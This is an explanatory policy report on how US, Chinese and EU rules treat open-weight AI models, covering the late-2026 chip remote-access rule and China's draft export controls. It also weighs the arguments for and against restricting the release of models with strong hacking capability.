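No general federal law requires a developer to test an open-weight model before publishing it. In 2026, the White House introduced a voluntary framework under which the government reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk. The Next Web reported that, as of August, the framework did not cover open-source models.

The administration has considered restricting Chinese models after release. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* relays a New York Times report that the White House prefers to ban specific Chinese models on national security grounds rather than all of them. One possible legal basis is the Commerce Department's power to prohibit technology transactions with foreign adversaries, which it used in 2024 against the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky. That ban soon made Kaspersky's product much less useful because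 customers needed regular updates from the company, whereas a downloaded model works without them. A ban could stop American hosts from serving a model and deter companies that fear penalties, but it would do little about private copies that nobody reports.

Governments have gone further in restricting their own use. The defence policy act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to remove AI made by DeepSeek and its parent company from its systems, and limits what contractors can use in Pentagon work. Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from state devices in early 2025. A private company with no government contracts can still run DeepSeek's models.

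State laws on frontier models apply to open-weight developers too, but only to those with very large training runs. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. They must publish a report when they deploy a new model. Publishing weights counts as deployment because the law's definition includes letting others modify or copy the model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. All covered developers must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, but they can report only the incidents they learn about, and they cannot see what happens on private machines.

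ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached 10²⁶ operations by 20 October, so SB 53 did not cover Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. Amazon easily exceeds the revenue limit and would have the full set of duties if it trained Ergo above the compute limit. A company that fine-tunes another developer's model is exempt unless it uses that much compute itself. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

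Congress may still change how these laws interact. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Politico reported in November that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, so that it would override only less strict state AI laws. The rewritten bill would also expand incident reporting.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

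The strictest new US measure concerns hardware. On 19 November, a Commerce Department rule took effect on remote access, the use of chips in somebody else's data centre. The department's export agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), had restricted shipments of advanced chips to China for years, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips abroad. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around those restrictions.

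The main provision requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. The same applies if the company has a parent in China, or is from Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026), or roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA. It applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres.

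Chips already installed can also fall under the rule. If a foreign data centre starts using them to serve a large Chinese customer, its operator needs permission from BIS, even if the operator is not an American company. Exporters have to keep records of how data centres check their customers. These checks are similar to those Heim and colleagues proposed for cloud companies, but they are meant to detect Chinese ownership rather than dangerous use.

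*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the rule as covering data centres in embargoed countries. The law firms' reading is more convincing because it matches BIS's stated aim of reaching data centres in third countries. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for buyers with US headquarters, as long as the exporter reports the sale.

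The limit affects training far more than running a finished model. A server with eight accelerators can run Kimi K3, and a Chinese company could rent about 40 such servers without reaching the limit. A European or American company could rent any number of them to run its agents, because the rule depends on where the customer is based, not on which model it runs.

Courts may also have to decide whether BIS had the authority to make the rule. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that providing computing power as a service fell outside its regulations, because the customer receives no goods or software. It had also asked Congress to pass a law covering remote access. The House passed such a bill in January, and lawmakers are now trying to add further chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently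 ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them.

The November rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS had never enforced. The Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it exempted published weights. The Commerce Department can still restrict individual models, as it briefly did with two Anthropic models in June.

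### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of export restrictions. Of these, 23 concern AI, including the weights of some large models. Developers would be barred from exporting six of the AI technologies and would need a licence to export the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

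The licence requirement would cover the weights, source code, architecture and training methods of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

- Training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- The model has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten in certain respects at the time of export.

Published accounts disagree about how the conditions combine. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says the size and ranking tests apply only to models trained on "important data", a Chinese legal term for information whose leak could endanger security or the economy. ChinaTalk, Jincheng Tongda & Neal and the law firm Akin treat the conditions as alternatives. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists models trained on important data as a separate item. These three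 are probably right, since they all go through the draft item by item.

No released Chinese model seems to meet the compute condition. ChinaTalk counts four released Chinese models with more than two trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8. Alibaba announced in September that it planned models with five to ten trillion. The third condition is the hardest to predict because the draft names no ranking organisation, and the rankings can measure usage, safety or training efficiency as well as performance. A small but very popular model could therefore need a licence.

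How a covered model leaves China matters as much as its size. The table combines the law firms' analyses with the Commerce Ministry's answers, as reported in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026).

| How a covered model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, website or app | Not an export of the model |
| As a lightweight version on a phone or PC | Not an export of the model, though the ministry has not defined "lightweight" in detail |
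| On the developer's own cloud abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| As weights handed to a foreign customer | Export, with an ordinary licence |
| As openly published weights | Export, with an automatic licence available; no control once the weights are public |

The ministry says that automatic licences would let developers export almost as soon as they file. The draft is therefore stricter about giving weights to one foreign bank than about releasing them to everyone, even though an open release cannot be undone. This makes sense as industrial policy, because open releases win users for Chinese models, but it does much less to prevent misuse. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told the South China Morning Post that it was unclear what quick clearance would mean in practice (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight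 ecosystem*).

Automatic licences would be available only for restricted technologies, not banned ones. The proposed ban covers AI technology that generates malicious code, if it meets certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure or government systems. Tools for finding software vulnerabilities would need a licence if they exceed certain benchmark scores. A general-purpose model such as GLM-5.3 can do both, and it is unclear whether the ministries would class it as banned, restricted or neither. The draft also restricts some agent technology, including task planning and tool use, so it could apply to Chinese harnesses as well as models.

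One part of the announcement has been in force since 16 October. Chinese companies must now register with the ministry before they export any of the listed technologies. IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces the ministry's explanation that companies must judge for themselves whether this duty applies. The duty covers selling technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad and passing control of its owner to a foreign company. Open publication is not explicitly included, but ChinaTalk notes that the registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which could include open releases.

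China's 2023 measures on generative AI require companies that serve the public to control what their models produce, but exempt organisations that use AI only internally. According to The Next Web, Graham Webster of Stanford says Chinese rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse.

### After the Chinese consultation closed

The consultation ended on 15 November, and the ministries do not seem to have published a final version since. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal.

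Companies continued to release open weights in the meantime. A social media account run by China's state broadcaster said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed both open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. This suggests that companies treat open publication as requiring registration. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, on 4 November, so neither the draft nor the registration duty prevented its release.

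Some developers became more cautious. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reports that Alibaba introduced the newest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The timing suggests that the draft played a part, but Alibaba also had commercial reasons to withhold the weights. It is also unclear how much hacking ability Moonshot removed, since Epoch AI thinks Kimi K3.1 Pro might surpass GLM-5.3 at hacking.

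### One model under three sets of rules

Suppose a Chinese laboratory trains a model with two trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for each token. It uses 40 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so the total is

6 × 50 billion × 40 trillion = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

The laboratory uploads the weights to Hugging Face under a standard open-source licence. The company that makes the billing program is based in Europe. It downloads the weights, fine-tunes the model on a billion tokens of its own code, and then runs it as an agent on its own server.

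The model is exactly at China's proposed size limit. The laboratory would be wise to register before the upload, as DeepSeek and MiniMax did, and under the draft it would later need an automatic licence too. A model with 1.9 trillion parameters would need one only if it ranked in the top ten. Once the weights are public, the European company needs no Chinese permission to use them.

In the EU, the laboratory has the full duties of a developer of a model with systemic risk, because its training run used more than 10²⁵ operations. It has to notify the Commission and appoint a representative in the EU. The Commission can fine it for ignoring these duties, though collecting the money from a company with no European business would be difficult.

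The billing company's fine-tuning takes 6 × 50 billion × 1 billion = 3 × 10²⁰ operations. The limit above which it would count as the developer of a new model is a third of the original training compute, or 4 × 10²⁴ operations, about 13,000 times as much. The company is therefore a deployer. Since repairing code is not a high-risk use, the AI Act does not require the company to keep logs, monitor the agent or have a way to stop it. If the company used the same agent to screen job applicants, it would have the duties of both the maker and the deployer of a high-risk system once those duties take effect.

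If the laboratory's licence had clearly excluded the EU, the Commission's guidelines would treat a company that put the model into service there as the model's developer. The billing company would then be responsible for testing a model it did not train.

US law does not bind the billing company, and the laboratory's training run is too small for California's law to apply. The chip rule matters only if the laboratory rented its computing power abroad. The rule's limit of 12 million units corresponds to 1.5 × 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations a second. If the laboratory achieved 40% of that, the training run would take about 230 days. The laboratory could therefore train the model within the limit, but slowly and with no computing power left for experiments.

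If the US government later banned the model, Hugging Face, an American company, would probably have to remove the model's page, but the billing company's copy would keep working. The billing company is the only organisation that could monitor the agent, and none of the three jurisdictions has an AI-specific rule requiring it to do so.

### Old copies and small models

Release rules apply once, when the weights leave the developer. No measure proposed since GLM-5.3 came out would require people who downloaded it to delete their copies. The Chinese draft explicitly exempts technology that is already public. ChinaTalk points out that this exemption gives developers a reason to publish large models before the final version takes effect.

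A published model can also become more dangerous without a new release that would trigger any of these rules. Further training alone made GLM-5.3 much better at hacking than GLM-5.2. If that training used less than a third of the original compute, an outside company could do the same without counting as a developer under the EU's guidelines. A better harness can also improve an agent without any further training.

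Another weakness of thresholds based on training compute is that the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. If it halves every nine months, the rate Pilz and colleagues cite for image recognition, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about two and a half years. A model trained with that much compute would be below California's limit and close to the EU's.

Qwen3.8-27B nearly matches the far larger GLM-5.2 on a general index. If Alibaba trained it on 40 trillion tokens, the run took about 6.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the compute thresholds of the EU, California and the Chinese draft.

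The EU can partly correct for this, because the Commission may designate a model as having systemic risk based on its abilities, even if its training compute was low. China's top-ten condition also depends on performance, but it compares models with their rivals at the time of export. A small model that in 2029 matches today's frontier would probably be far from the top ten, so its developer could export it without a licence.

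## Should the release of capable open weights be restricted?

People who argue about restricting open weights often have different restrictions in mind. In July 2026, some US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models. Others want developers to pass safety tests before publishing weights, to delay publication by some months, or never to publish models with certain abilities. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote on the company's website that a ban on use by American companies would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. A restriction can keep weights from attackers only if it takes effect before publication. Whether such a restriction is worthwhile depends on how much harm the release would add and how much everyone else would lose without it.

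### Measuring the harm a release adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call the added harm marginal risk. It is the risk that open models create beyond what closed models and older tools, such as web search, already make possible. They propose six steps for estimating it:

1. Name the threat, including who would attack, how, and with what resources.
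2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. In two preliminary assessments of their own, they found considerable marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent, because anyone can fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person. They found little marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had free tools for this and defenders could use the same ones.

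This way of thinking also shaped US policy. An executive order of October 2023 required the Commerce Department to report on the benefits and risks of open weights. One of its agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, published the report in July 2024. The agency concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions at the time, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act, possibly by restricting access, if they grew.

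The evidence on hacking has changed since 2024, when Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which attackers had successfully used open models to automate the search for security flaws. They also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. By the end of 2026, criminals had used open-weight agents to break into hundreds of organisations.

### An agent six months behind the frontier

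Suppose a small criminal group wants to break into organisations that are slow to install updates, and a developer publishes an open-weight agentic model that trails the frontier by six months. To judge how much the release helps the group, it is more relevant to compare the model with the best agent the group can already run without interference, often an earlier open-weight model, than with the better closed models that already exist. The group can't use those closed models freely, because providers restrict them with customer vetting and classifiers.

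By that comparison, GLM-5.3 added a lot, since it solved more than three times as many of ExploitGym's hacking tasks as GLM-5.2. But many attackers in the autumn campaigns relied on default passwords and old flaws. GLM-5.2 was already good enough for that work, so the newer model probably added less to such attacks than the benchmark suggests.

The answer also depends on whether the test is applied to a single release or to a rule covering all releases. Acting alone, Z.ai could perhaps have delayed the spread of this ability only until Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, while a rule that also bound Moonshot could have delayed it longer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a large overall risk.

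According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations don't systematically compare an open-weight model with existing tools and closed models. The framework recommends that developers test again after a material change in training, tools or agent capabilities, because a comparison on release day can't show how much harm people will later do with the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

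Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI compared a maliciously fine-tuned version of it with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, none of which it had fine-tuned in the same way. Wallace and colleagues gave extra weight to the change in malicious capability relative to existing models, because OpenAI would have few ways to intervene after the release. An attacker could have fine-tuned the other models too, so the comparison probably overstated how much capability gpt-oss added. Overstating it was safer than understating it, because nobody can reverse the release.

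### What defenders can do with the lag

The adaptation-window argument treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare. AISI estimates that defenders with access to the strongest closed models have four to seven months to act before similar abilities might become available without the same safeguards.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner bases a policy on the falling cost of reproducing any given ability. A government can watch a few enormous computing clusters if it wants to slow the leading developers, but it has to watch more and more machines, eventually including gaming PCs, if it wants to keep a fixed ability away from criminals. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until the government has to scrutinize anyone with a large enough plot of land because of the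 traces in the soil.

Toner was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous models away from malicious actors by tracking chips, protecting weights from theft and building safeguards into AI. She is open to each of these measures but thinks trying to prevent the models' spread indefinitely would be ineffective and a threat to freedom. She would rather use the time before they spread to train the operators of critical infrastructure, add new AI abilities to widely used defensive software and plan for recovery from large attacks. For biological threats, her suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment.

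*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes a related case for reducing the harm a capability is expected to cause at a given level of spread. It presents this as a complement to controlling what developers build and how it spreads, which gets harder as the number of developers grows. Toner also supports some delay, and values the current practice of keeping new frontier models private at first because it lengthens the window for adaptation.

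### Are software updates fast enough?

A security team with early access to a closed model might find a flaw in a hospital's patient records software 30 days after the model becomes available. Suppose the supplier takes 60 days to write and test a fix, and the hospital takes another 60 to install it, the slow end of the 30 to 60 days that many organisations take for a critical flaw. The hospital is then safe on day 150. It has about two months to spare if an open-weight model catches up after seven months, but if one catches up after four, attackers have about a month to use the flaw.

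The first two periods in this example are guesses, but they show that a few months can matter. Finding flaws also isn't enough, because a flaw found with Mythos Preview stays dangerous to a hospital until the supplier fixes it and the hospital installs the fix.

A window also helps more with old flaws than with new ones, because once a capable open-weight model is public, attackers can use it to exploit each newly patched flaw before everyone has installed the update. GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes into working attacks within two days. A browser that updates itself every week may keep the damage small, but a hospital that takes 30 days to install updates can't. Defenders therefore need to use the window to make updating faster, for example by replacing systems that someone has to update by hand.

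The organisations that were successfully attacked through old flaws in 2026 had already had plenty of time to fix them. A longer delay would help them only if somebody also gave them the money or staff to install updates.

In biology, six months may be much too short. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help somebody weaponise a virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute) that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can put controls on these now. Even so, the case for withholding an ability is stronger in biology than in software. The loss may also be smaller, since leaving specialist virology out of the training data does little harm to a coding agent.

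### The case for restriction

The main argument for restriction is that a developer can publish a model later but can never take it back. Suppose a developer thinks a release has a 90% chance of bringing a net benefit of 20 units and a 10% chance of doing net harm of 100. Publishing immediately has an expected value of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8. Suppose also that two months of testing would lose 1 unit by delaying the benefits.

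| What the tests can detect | Expected value of testing before deciding |
|---|---|
| Every harmful case | 17 |
| Half of the harmful cases | 12 |
| Nothing | 7 |

With these invented numbers, waiting is clearly better if the tests are informative and slightly worse if they aren't. The calculation assumes that the developer will cancel the release if the tests go badly, and that no competitor publishes an equally dangerous model in the meantime.

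Open weights also remain available after newer models are released, so an attacker in December 2026 could choose among GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and all their predecessors. Toner acknowledges that a new technique could suddenly make such models much better at hacking.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI says the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities", The Next Web reports. He argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders such as hospitals. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness, with each model's tier depending on a risk assessment and demonstrated safety.

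Amodei wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and says Anthropic has never advocated a ban, so his position is narrower than some accounts suggest. He accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. He also wants tighter chip controls and action against large-scale distillation.

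Kapoor and Narayanan object that trying to keep AI capabilities from spreading relies on a single chokepoint, which one breakthrough in cheaper training could remove. They prefer to invest in resilience, the capacity of institutions to withstand attacks and recover. They cite as a precedent the automated tools that have long found software flaws on a scale no human could match. These tools were free to everyone, and defenders made good use of them.

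The precedent is helpful but incomplete, because the older tools mostly found flaws, while the agents of 2026 can also build an attack and carry it out inside a network. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves expect a difficult transition and say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk. They accept that limiting access to advanced AI might help in the short run. They also concede that US governments have done little to build resilience, partly because doing so requires many institutions to cooperate.

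### The July 2026 letter and the interests behind it

The best-known recent case against restriction is Nvidia's open letter of 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which had 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Mistral and Hugging Face. Microsoft's copy of the letter (2026) later included OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 companies among the signatories by 2 August.

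The signatories acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified copies are difficult to trace. They argue that prohibition is the wrong response because defenders need models comparable to attackers' models. They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. On competition, they say open weights let customers choose a cheaper model for each task and avoid depending on one supplier.

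Many of the signatories would also profit from this outcome. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, notes that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and that its largest customers are trying to rely on it less. Replit, which builds products on other companies' models, gets cheaper models and more control over them. Hosting companies that signed, such as Fireworks, charge customers to run open weights. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may worry about the government deciding which models a company can offer. According to Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI*, Meta's open models undercut its closed rivals without hurting its advertising business.

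Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Anthropic sells access to closed models, which compete with cheaper open-weight ones. Hindustan Times reports that Amodei's preferred measures favour companies that already own a lot of computing power. OpenAI and Google have much the same business model but took the opposite side, so commercial interest doesn't fully explain either position.

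Amodei agrees with the signatories about competition and customer control but disagrees with them mainly about security. He thinks it at least as likely that broad access will help attackers more than defenders, and that openness will make safeguards harder to develop. The signatories argue by analogy with open-source software, but the analogy is weak on one point, because a program's maintainers can send users a fix, while nobody can make users of an old model install a safer version.

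### What restriction would cost

Open weights have benefits besides any help they give defenders. Organisations can keep confidential data on their own machines. Researchers can repeat an experiment on a fixed model, which they can't do once a company retires a closed one. Kapoor and colleagues add that safety filters can make some research on closed models impossible, although some studies need training data as well as weights.

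Open weights also let more people decide what a model may do. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute told MIT Technology Review that preventing a concentration of power is the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). But Kapoor and colleagues expect open models to increase competition only among companies that build on them, not among the few that supply chips and computing power.

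The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June gave customers a practical reason to value open weights. In Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*, Haitham Mengad, who co-founded a music start-up, compared losing Fable to losing a drug. A business with a copy of an open-weight model can keep working when a provider or government ends access to a closed one. The same applies to a country that would otherwise depend on American services.

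Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* calls open-weight models the one thing that lets activists fight authoritarianism. These models can protect dissidents from a provider that might hand over their records, but they also keep surveillance agencies from losing access to their tools, as with Lakana 360 in Mali.

How much a restriction would hurt legitimate users depends on whether a developer can separate a model's dangerous ability from its useful ones. Most companies that want a private coding assistant don't need a model that can build browser exploits, but the skills overlap so much that a strict limit on hacking ability might also deny these companies the best coding agents.

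### Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2

When agents broke into Hugging Face in July, its security team had to analyse a record of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that closed models' safeguards blocked the work because the requests contained real attack commands, so the team switched to GLM-5.2 on its own servers.

Using GLM-5.2, the team reconstructed the order of events, worked out which credentials the attackers had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. It advises defenders to choose and test a self-hosted model before an emergency.

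Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stopped this attack could fend off millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated. One successful investigation doesn't show that defenders will gain more than attackers overall, especially since Hugging Face has expert staff and suitable servers that a small hospital lacks. Hugging Face says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

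Giving approved defenders less restricted closed models would solve only part of the problem, because Hugging Face would still have had to send the stolen credentials outside its own systems. But the team used GLM-5.2 to read logs, not to develop attacks. The episode is therefore good evidence that defenders need capable open-weight models, but much weaker evidence that they need every increase in hacking ability to be public.

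### Disagreements about facts and about values

Better evidence could settle some of the dispute:

| Question | Evidence for restriction | Evidence for open release |
|---|---|---|
| How much does a release add to what attackers can do? | In trials, attackers with the new model break into far more test networks than those with an older open-weight model | The two groups do about equally well |
| Does extra time help defenders? | Hospitals and small firms install many more fixes with each extra month | Installation levels off early, and most victims fall to old flaws |
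| Who gains more from open weights? | Break-ins rise after major releases, even at organisations with good security | Defenders with open-weight models fix flaws faster than attackers exploit them |
| Would a restriction last? | US and Chinese developers follow the same rule | Another developer soon publishes an equally capable model |

Even if everyone accepted the same measurements, they would still disagree about other questions, such as who has to prove their case. Kapoor and Narayanan want stronger justification for a restriction when the harm is only anticipated and the burden falls on companies that would not cause it themselves. Supporters of precaution want the developer to show that the model is safe to release, because nobody can undo a release.

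People also disagree about whose losses matter most. A restriction might protect hospital patients who have never used an open-weight model but hurt a small company that can't afford anything else. People who fear that one government could cut off a whole country's access to AI may accept more cybercrime to prevent that, while those who trust that government, or whose local hospital has just lost its records, may not accept it.

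Both sides have said what evidence should count. Amodei wants tests to determine whether open models pose an increased risk, so convincing results showing little added danger should make him more willing to accept the release of capable weights. The letter's signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", so serious attacks that investigators trace to a particular release should make them more willing to accept limits. But investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, so harm could continue for a long time before anyone demonstrates it.
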